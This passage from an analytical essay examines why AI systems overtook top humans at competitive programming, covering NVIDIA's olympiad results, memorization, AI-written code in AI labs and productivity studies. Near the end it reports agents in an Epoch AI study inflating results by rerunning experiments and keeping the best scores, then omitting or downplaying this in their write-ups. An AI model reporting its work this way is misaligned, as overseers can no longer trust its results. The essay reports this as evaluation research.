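The comparison is reasonable as a measure of what a customer can get in four hours. At $100 an hour, $1,300 would pay an expert for 13 hours, so the agent cost only about three times as much as one person working through the contest. The human score it beat was also selected from many attempts, since it was the best of 804 people's. Neither OpenAI nor the GrandCode team has published comparable costs, so their wins can't be defended in the same way.

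Unequal computing power also can't fully explain these wins, since AlphaCode had a million attempts per problem and finished in the middle of the field. Extra attempts help when the model sometimes succeeds and a checker can identify the successes. A company could generate 4,773 essays for the same money, but without a reliable judge of essays, it would have no good way to pick the best.

AtCoder has had to deal with the question among its human entrants. It used to let them consult AI in heuristic contests but not automate the cycle of trying, scoring and improving. ALE-Agent had special permission to automate it. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans nearly all use of generative AI in the short contests from 29 August 2026, partly because people who pay for expensive plans may get better models, longer reasoning and more trials. For long contests, AtCoder plans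 one division without AI and another with it. Later it may provide an official AI service with the same credit limit for everyone. This would make contests fairer between AI users but wouldn't settle how much credit is equivalent to one unaided person.

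## How much comes from existing code and solved problems

Contest programming has automatic judges, but it also has a large archive of solved problems, and the web has a much larger amount of ordinary code. AI may have succeeded early at coding because models had so much to imitate. If so, the judges mattered less than these examples, and AI should do well wherever people have left a large written record.

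### The archive

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted 21.5 million public Python repositories (project folders) and 18.7 million Java ones on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2025. The web also has code in tutorials, manuals and forum answers, often with explanations. For the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA extracted 428 billion tokens from web pages that contain code. Someone reading five tokens a second without sleep would need about 2,700 years to read them all. The model's full pretraining run covered 25 trillion tokens. The corpus for the Chinese models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contained more than 32 trillion tokens, with mathematics and code among its core components.

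The contest archive is much smaller, but its problems come with solutions and often tests. NVIDIA gathered 22,000 problems for the study in which Ginsburg reports the company's olympiad results. The problems came from online platforms and from 16 families of regional and international contests over the last two decades. An automated system collected each problem's statement, limits and reference solutions, along with the official tests where available.

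Training on this archive exposes a model to most of the standard methods many times. For example, the running total that solves the shop problem is a textbook technique that contest programmers call prefix sums. Reinforcement learning needs this earlier exposure because it strengthens only what a model already tries.

### The same tasks in rare languages

Giagnorio and colleagues tested the data explanation by translating 227 hard programming tasks, with their tests, into nine languages that differ in how much public code they have. In Python and Java, four models solved about 59 to 89 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. In five languages with between 22,000 and 981,000 repositories, the models solved 27 to 84 percent. In Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with 2,900 and 400 repositories, they solved 0 to 1 percent.

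Tests check a Gleam program as easily as a Python one, so verifiability cannot explain the collapse. But the ranges for common and less common languages overlap a good deal, which suggests that much of what a model learns in one language carries over once it knows the basics of another. Continued pretraining on code from about 2,400 Gleam and MoonBit repositories raised success to about 15 percent. Also transferring the ability to follow instructions from a finished model raised it above 25 percent. All four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old by 2026.

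*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in any of five esoteric languages, even with documentation and up to five rounds of corrections based on error messages. These languages are deliberately awkward, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The scores also don't closely follow the amount of public code. The best result was in Befunge-98, which had 86 tagged repositories on GitHub, while the best score in Brainfuck, which had 2,028, was 6.2 percent. Some of the failure must therefore come from the difficulty of the languages themselves.

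Neither experiment used test results to train models in the rare languages. The experiments show that a model needs some familiarity with a language before checks help it much, but not how much practice against checks could then improve it. Such practice could not begin if the model's success rate were zero.

### Feedback at every token

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a model learns more from code than from the same amount of other material. Programming languages have strict grammars, so every valid program shows what the rules allow. Many errors have an exact location, such as the line that uses an undeclared variable. Programs also consist of reusable parts, such as a sorting function that does the same job in a web server as in a contest entry. A model that learns to predict existing programs gets feedback on all of this at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward gives it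 one bit for the whole attempt.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a solution to the shop problem has 150 tokens, and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.7. Each token then supplies −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits of new information, and the whole program supplies about 77 bits. A verdict on the model's own attempt supplies at most one bit, and the model may generate tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning to get it. If the model passes only 2 percent of the time, the average falls to 0.14 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the expected failure. But many of the 77 bits concern trivia, such as whether the author called a variable "sum" or "total", while the verdict concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

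Zhao sorts learning tasks into five levels by the quality of their feedback.

| Level | Feedback | What the learner can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing separates right guesses from wrong ones | The halting problem |
| 1 | Adversarial | The target moves in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Single observations mislead, but many together settle the question | Spam detection |
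| 3 | Indirect | Wrong guesses eventually fail, but nothing confirms a right one | Program testing |
| 4 | Direct | A check settles every answer at once | Compilation, formal proofs |

On this account, progress from extra data and computing power should be more predictable at the higher levels. Code generation draws on levels 3 and 4. Pretraining is level 3, because the model sees valid programs but nobody marks its mistakes. Developers add level 4 feedback by using compilers and tests to filter training data and score attempts.

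Zhao therefore does not attribute coding's early success to the quantity of code, and points out that there is even more ordinary prose. Zhao replies that reinforcement learning succeeded on contest problems because code has compilers and tests to guide it, and that it has always started from a model with extensive pretraining. This describes the contest systems fairly, but Zhao thereby concedes that checks were still essential after the models had learned by imitation.

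The paper has no experiments, and its argument about density also applies to prose, since pretraining gives a signal at every token of a poem or a legal opinion too. The training software does not compile the programs in its data, and it calculates the penalty for a wrong bracket the same way as for a wrong adjective, so density alone cannot explain why AI became strong at code before essays. Code differs from prose in that it has a strict grammar and people have usually run it before publishing it, and both of these are forms of checkability.

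The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. Zhao gives program testing as an example of level 3 but elsewhere counts test suites as level 4 feedback. Zhao's claim that language models cannot prove mathematical theorems was already false. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, published in December 2025, mentions 920,000 machine-written traces with computer-verified proofs. Zhao's scheme has held up better than this claim, since it puts formal proof at level 4, where Zhao predicts reliable progress.

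### From 130 points to 468

NVIDIA's study is a more direct test because it measured one model after each stage of training. The model has 30 billion adjustable numbers and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The table shows its average results with one attempt per problem. The last column is the benchmark from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a set of difficult contest problems.

| Stage | IOI 2025 (points of 600) | ICPC 2025 (% solved) | LiveCodeBench Pro (% solved) |
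|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| After SFT | 280 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

For the supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stronger model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1.2 million solutions with reasoning. It wrote an average of about 55 for each of the 22,000 problems, with more for the hard ones, and in some examples it improved on an earlier solution. NVIDIA trained its model on the whole set three times, and most of the gain came in the first pass.

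The reinforcement learning used GRPO on 2,847 problems. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems and earned a reward only for programs that received full credit. NVIDIA kept the version from step 39, which did best on a separate set of 372 problems. By then the olympiad score had risen by 11 points.

GenCorrect then raised the score to 468 without any more training. It is a method of repeated correction that uses the olympiad's allowance of 50 submissions per problem in five rounds of ten:

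1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system groups programs with similar code and picks ten that differ from one another, without knowing their scores.
3. It submits the ten and receives a score for each subtask.
4. It shows the model the best score so far on every subtask, along with a few earlier programs that have different strengths. The model picks a subtask that still has points to gain and writes new programs for it.

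The average score rose from 361 after one round to 468 after five, above the 438.3 required for gold. The four rounds of feedback from the judge added about 108 points, nearly ten times as many as the reinforcement learning did. The ICPC judge only accepts or rejects a program, which gives a model less information than subtask scores do. On the ICPC problems, the model went from 8.6 to 9.4 solved out of 12 and then stopped improving.

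### The live run at IOI 2026

For the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA used a much larger model with 550 billion parameters. In the earlier experiments, fine-tuning had raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from about 273 to 304, and GenCorrect had raised the score to 502. Reinforcement learning was impractical at this size, so the company focused on better examples and more attempts. It switched to a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2, which raised the single-attempt score to 59.4 percent of the available points.

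NVIDIA then stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which cut the score to 52.8 percent but made the model 3.7 times faster. The speed was worth the lower score because the judge and other checks could find the best of many attempts. In the final round the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. It also wrote test generators and a script to rank the programs. The system ran every program on 100 of the generated inputs and submitted the ten that the script ranked highest.

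This run scored 535.4 points, beating the 498.27 of Xu Qiwen of China, the overall champion according to Xinhua. NVIDIA says its system had the same five hours a day and the same limit on submissions as the contestants, and no internet access. The system was not an official entrant, and the olympiad did not supervise it. It used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, far more computing power than any contestant had.

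A single run could have been lucky, but NVIDIA later ran the ordinary version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so it would usually have beaten Xu, though its worst run would have lost by about three points.

### What the small gain from reinforcement learning shows

The smaller model gained 150 points from imitation and 11 from practice against tests. When NVIDIA tried reinforcement learning without the new fine-tuning, the score rose only from 130 to about 149 after 30 steps. These results support the data explanation only weakly, because the imitation and practice stages were very unequal in size. The model saw 3.6 million worked examples, counting repeats, but made only about 40,000 attempts of its own. Its 39 practice steps, of 64 problems each, did not cover the training set once. More steps might not have helped,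 since NVIDIA chose the stopping point by results on the separate problems, but a larger set of problems might have.

The starting model, too, had already learned from contest problems. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, its pretraining and fine-tuning data both included answers to contest problems by DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. NVIDIA then gave it reinforcement learning on 22,000 contest tasks, with up to 50 tests for each. The 130 points therefore already reflected a good deal of both imitation and practice, and the later training showed how much more of both could add. NVIDIA's larger starting model had a similar history. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), extra reinforcement learning on 3,500 contest problems added just 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench v6 to a model already strong at reasoning.

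The worked examples are a bigger complication. DeepSeek made its V4 models by first training more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. It fine-tuned each specialist and then trained it with GRPO, using simple rules or test cases to check answers wherever a task allowed it. DeepSeek then merged the specialists by distillation. The final model wrote its own attempts, and at every token the training software moved its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The final model thus learned what the specialists had learned from practice, through the dense, token-by-token feedback that Zhao recommends.

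When NVIDIA's model copied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was therefore learning indirectly from verdicts on many earlier attempts. The 150 points measure the value of imitating a model trained on checks, which is very different from imitating human programmers. Archived human solutions are usually finished programs, perhaps with a short explanation, and seldom include the false starts and corrections that led to them. No archive has 55 full records of human reasoning for each of 22,000 problems.

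Models trained by imitation also mostly scored lower than their teachers. On the 2025 olympiad problems, NVIDIA's smaller model earned 48.5 percent of the points after all its training, while its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, earned 55.3 percent. The larger model earned 59.4 percent, and its teacher, GLM-5.2, earned 66.0 percent. The smaller model beat its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro, by 71.6 to 69.5 percent, so the teacher's score is not a strict limit. Still, a developer can copy a strong solver only after someone has trained one.

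The archive's usefulness for training also depends on the checks. Of NVIDIA's 22,000 problems, only about 4,000 had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and 3,219 remained after the company dropped those that took too long to run. The other 85 percent could supply material for imitation but no rewards. The tests existed because contest organisers needed them to judge people.

A cleaner experiment would start with a pretrained model that had never seen a reasoning model's answers. One copy would imitate human solutions and another would practise against tests, using the same amount of computation. NVIDIA's study was not designed to make this comparison. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues came closer. In that experiment, extra mathematics in pretraining made later practice far more useful. The present evidence suggests that training on existing text enables a model to succeed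 sometimes, and that checks then improve it, including checks that another company ran on another model whose answers it learned from.

### Memorization

A model's training data is contaminated when it includes test problems or their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Contamination is hard to check directly because most leading developers do not release their training data (*Test of Time*, 2025). Many studies instead compare a model's results on problems from before and after the date its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) made this easy for programming by collecting dated problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, so researchers can score each model only on problems published after that date.

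Early results gave good reason to suspect that models were benefiting from problems they had already seen. According to *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), LiveCodeBench showed that memorization had inflated leading models' scores on older problems. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that all three models it tested did better on math contest problems from before their cutoff dates, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14.4 percent. But only a fifth of the problems were from after Gemini's cutoff, and the effect was mixed or reversed in some contests.

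*InteractBench* (2026) found less evidence of memorization in six newer model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It measured success on problems released after a cutoff year, then moved the cutoff forward step by step. If a model had memorized everything up to a certain date, its score should have dropped suddenly once all the remaining problems were newer. The scores changed only gradually, so it is unlikely that the models had memorized one large block of answers, though this test would not reveal small amounts of memorization spread over many years.

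Even a clear drop in scores on newer problems may only mean that those problems are harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a difference in scores between an older and a newer benchmark does not isolate the effect of memorization. Contest problems partly avoid this difficulty because human results on the same problems show whether they have become harder. Having seen a problem also does not guarantee a solution. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, all the problems were older than the models' training cutoffs, and the models still did badly on some hard types.

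*LiveCodeBench Pro* collected problems before any solutions or hints were online, but this keeps the solutions out of a model's training data only if that data ends before they appear. By the time NVIDIA used the benchmark, together with the 2025 olympiad problems, the answers had been public for months. NVIDIA removed all these problems from its own training examples and looked for near-copies, but it couldn't control what DeepSeek-V4-Flash had been trained on. The 468 points on the 2025 olympiad are therefore weaker evidence of ability than the 535.4 in 2026, when NVIDIA's system worked on the problems before their public release.

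In a live contest, an AI is unlikely to be remembering answers, but it may still be remembering methods. A new problem that asks for the longest run of days with takings totalling exactly 7, instead of zero, would need only a small change to the running-total program. But human contestants also study old problems, and recognising a familiar method in a new problem is a large part of their skill. A close match to an old problem also does not easily explain the hardest results. No human finalist in Tokyo solved problem E, so if the archive held a close match, some of the world's most practised contest programmers failed to recognise it.

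## Short feedback loops and AI-written code

A model can work through thousands of archived contest problems in days because a judge marks each attempt almost at once. This speed is one of the five properties on Wei's list, but developing an AI system also involves slower feedback. An attempt and its verdict take seconds to minutes. A research experiment, in which developers change the training and see whether the model improves, takes hours to weeks. After releasing a product, a company may need months or years to learn how people use it.

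Contest programming has an unusually short first loop. AI coding may also shorten the second loop, because experiments on AI are programs and AI now writes much of their code.

### From seconds to years

If each check takes ten seconds, 1,000 machines can complete 8.64 million checks a day, or about 6.3 billion over the length of a two-year diet trial.

With enough volunteers, researchers could test a thousand diets at once, but running trials in parallel would not speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as rounds of reinforcement learning. If each round took 20 minutes, the 39 rounds that NVIDIA used for its smaller contest model would take 13 hours. If each round had to wait for a two-year trial, they would take 78 years.

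Reasoning would take up most of those 20 minutes. A model may write 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, which takes about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second, a hundred times as long as a ten-second check. A company would need 100,000 such attempts running at once to keep 1,000 checking machines busy. Slow tests can also hold up training, which is why NVIDIA dropped some problems.

Fast feedback also helps a model after training. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, without waiting for a person. In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, predicts that the quality of such feedback will eventually limit what agents can do. He thinks this will overturn common ideas about which software is easy. A website looks simple, but someone has to try it to find out whether people can use it. A database's storage software is harder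 for a human to write, but its requirements are precise enough for automatic tools to check. Agents already do well at making programs faster, where they can time the result. They do worse at programs that run several tasks at once, where mistakes may silently corrupt data long after the tests have passed.

The experiment loop is slower because testing a training method usually requires training a model with it. Nous Research's main run took four days on 48 chips, or 4,608 chip-hours. OpenRSI, a project that tests AI agents on AI research, lists 18,432 chip-hours for one run of its pretraining task, which would take about 18 hours on 1,000 chips or 16 days on 48. Results also vary by chance, so careful researchers repeat a run before trusting a small gain.

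More computing power cannot speed up every kind of feedback. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. Software is quicker to try out than drugs, but a company still needs months to learn whether customers keep using a new product.

### How coding models help build their successors

People build AI systems largely by writing software, so a model that gets better at programming can help its developer at several steps in training the next model. Improvement in a skill like writing sonnets does little to help with that work.

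A coding model can write training environments, which combine a task with the software that lets a model attempt it and scores the result. For example, one might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. The coding model can also write generators and validators for the tests, as agents did for *CodeContests+*. With more environments and better tests, the next model trains on more tasks and gets fewer false rewards.

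Researchers also need code for experiments, such as a change to the training algorithm, a script that starts twenty runs, and another that compares them. They need more code for the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips working together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally take two or three days. AI also increasingly writes the tests and checks the code in AI development, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

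If AI-written code helps produce a better model sooner, that model can do the same work better for its successor. But the loop from one model to the next also includes training runs and human decisions, so faster coding shortens only part of it. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous cuts the total only by half. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

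OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of which steps AI has taken over. It sorts OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, all the categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers were also asking one another for less help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

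### How much of the code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that 75 percent of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

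OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of OpenAI's coding tool, found that the median researcher at the company generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

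Outsiders can check only the code that AI companies publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17 percent of proposed changes carried traces of AI use, up from none in early 2024. This figure is a minimum, because AI-written code doesn't always leave a trace. It is consistent with the much higher figures companies give for their private code, but can't confirm them.

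None of these figures measures how much faster the work gets done. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might now spend the whole day instructing an agent, correcting its 80 lines and writing another 20. AI would then write 80 percent of the code, but the day's output would be the same. A share of lines also counts a line in a copied settings file the same as one that fixes a serious bug, and it leaves out who decided what to build.

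Anthropic's figure for total output avoids the first problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But if Claude wrote 80 percent of that code, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times everything engineers used to merge, and engineers who have largely handed coding over to an agent are unlikely to be typing more than before. The discrepancy probably comes from two things mentioned in Anthropic's footnotes, which are gaps in how it attributes code to Claude and lines that other software generated automatically. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

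### Whether developers work faster

Early experiments on coding tools gave conflicting results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an autocomplete tool, which suggests code as they type, finished 26 percent more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

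From February to June 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

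METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. The intervals around both estimates include zero. METR also warns that the estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also unclear how much time each task takes.

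A study of one company over a longer period found larger gains. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they produced. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, meeting the target in the tenth month.

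Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate gains that grow as people use AI more. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

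The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise either. But each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. This difference may help explain the slowdown METR found, since its developers were working on established projects that they already knew well.

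#### From code to finished software

Code review slows work at other companies too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that gains in coding only partly carried over to the firms' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, found that AI increased the code they wrote more than the software they released. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.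 On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly AI's work can replace the human work that remains. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and grows as one can more easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on coding and on human work such as review, output is

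*Y* = ((*c*^−3 + *h*^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

where *c* is the amount of coding, *h* is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. If coding rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by just 26 percent. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the result is close to the 30 percent increase in releases.

These findings are a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's eightfold increase. Quartz (2026) reported that the latest tools in the same study raised lines of code by 741 percent, to about 8.4 times the earlier amount, and releases by 20 percent. An eightfold increase in lines of code can therefore accompany a much smaller increase in finished software.

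### From faster coding to faster research

An AI company's researchers don't mainly produce app releases, so their gains could be larger. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what Anthropic's figure would mean for research, though other METR staff dispute the analysis. The simplest version assumes that research output is proportional to *q*^*β* × *r*^(1−*β*), where *q* is the amount of code, *r* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. If *β* is one half and only the amount of code changes, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research per person.

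This exceeds the twofold limit under Amdahl's law, which assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In Kwa's formula, extra code can replace other work. For example, a researcher could run ten versions of an experiment instead of spending a week working out which is most promising.

The answer also depends on whether the new lines are as useful as the old ones. Kwa notes that developers in METR's first trial wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83, eight times the lines would be equivalent to 4.4 times the old code, and the formula would give about 2.1 times as much research. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, such as a tool for drawing diagrams that nobody would have built by hand.

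Kwa rejects an elasticity as low as the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found, at least for Anthropic. Even at 0.3, researchers would have to write code 114 times faster than before and spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. But Kwa takes the eightfold output at face value. Research may be more flexible than releasing software, or lines of code may be a poor measure of what Anthropic's researchers produce. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

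The pace of research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses analyst Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, 2.83 times as much research labour with the same compute speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't all be credited to AI-written code. OpenAI's agents also still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

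### Improving a program and inventing a method

AI can already beat people at some parts of AI research. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it is a poor guide to speed-ups in real training runs, but the models and the human started from the same code. The task closely resembles a heuristic contest, and the model can try again with little delay.

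In a longer project, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They could measure their progress by how far they closed the gap between the weak model's results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

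The results were much worse when Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes giving 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a better way to train a model after pretraining. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO or had internet access.

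On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15 percent. This gain also seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve the results.

Both agents nevertheless reported larger gains than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so weak methods looked useful by chance. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the results. One described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. People then had to check every result by hand, which cancels some of the time AI saves.

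The test had a numerical score, so checkability alone was not enough for success. Slow feedback probably contributed to the failure. If one experiment used 50 chip-hours, the whole budget would allow only 60 experiments, whereas an agent can time thousands of small changes to a program. But slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was completing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still did not match its results. Astra scored highest with a partial version of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several failed experiments, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too. A single invention is a small sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

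### Whether the help came early enough

AI-written code could have caused the contest victories only if AI companies were using it heavily while they developed the winning systems. The table compares the dates.

| When | Contest result | AI help with coding around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi places in the 49th percentile at the IOI | Claude writes a low single-digit share of Anthropic's code |
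| July 2025 | OpenAI's model comes second in the AtCoder heuristic final | METR's first trial, which ended in June, finds a 19 percent slowdown |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's system solves all twelve ICPC problems | Anthropic's code output per person is 2.5 times its old level in the following quarter |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's system wins both AtCoder finals | Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's code in May, and OpenAI's agents work longer hours than its researchers |

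AI-written code came mostly too late to contribute to the results up to September 2025. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025, and at the start of 2026 its median researcher still used agents only modestly. By then, OpenAI's systems had beaten every human team at the ICPC. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes the model o3 as already great at competitive programming before further reinforcement learning on everyday development work produced Codex.

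Researchers did have weaker tools earlier. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI support, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. If autocomplete made AI researchers 26 percent more productive at coding, as in the trials by Cui and colleagues, Kwa's formula gives about 12 percent more research per person. After allowing for computing power, progress would be about 7 percent faster, a gain of less than a month a year. There may also be a few heavy users whom the median doesn't reflect, but they would have had to be very productive to change the estimate much.

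Models have also long produced material for training and testing other models, an older kind of help that figures for AI-written code don't count. AlphaCode used a model to write test inputs in 2022, and NVIDIA trained models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This help probably did more for the early contest results than coding assistants did, though OpenAI's publications on its contest systems don't show how much those systems benefited from it.

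AI-written code had more time to affect the AtCoder victories of July 2026. OpenAI's Minaiev estimates that the system would have failed at most of the problems six months earlier, and during those six months OpenAI's researchers went from modest to daily use of agents. If OpenAI's progress was 1.77 times as fast throughout that period, as Kwa's figures imply for Anthropic, six months brought as much progress as 10.6 months at the old pace. Without AI-written code, the same system might then have been ready around the end of 2026. The assumed speedup is generous, because heavy use of agents began only partway through the period.

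A general speed-up of this kind helps AI improve at essays and legal advice as well as contests, so it cannot by itself explain why AI surpassed the best humans at contests first. It could favour checkable tasks to the extent that companies use it to build more environments and tests.

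## Commercial value and what AI companies choose to train

A company could build training environments for crosswords as well as for computer code. Hardly anyone would pay for a better crossword solver, whereas businesses spend billions of dollars a year on AI that writes software. AI may therefore have pulled ahead in programming because companies expected to earn the most there. The argument has four steps:

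1. Businesses pay well for programming, so AI that can do it brings in a lot of revenue.
2. Companies that expect this revenue build more coding environments, and give coding more computing power, data and staff.
3. Models improve most at what their developers train them on most.
4. The resulting skill carries over to contest problems.

The evidence for the first step is strong. The others are harder to establish, and the last is the most doubtful.

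### What coding earns

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of software developers at $133,080 a year in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. The country has about 1.7 million of them, so their pay totals roughly $225 billion a year. A company whose AI did a tenth of their work could charge a great deal and still save employers money.

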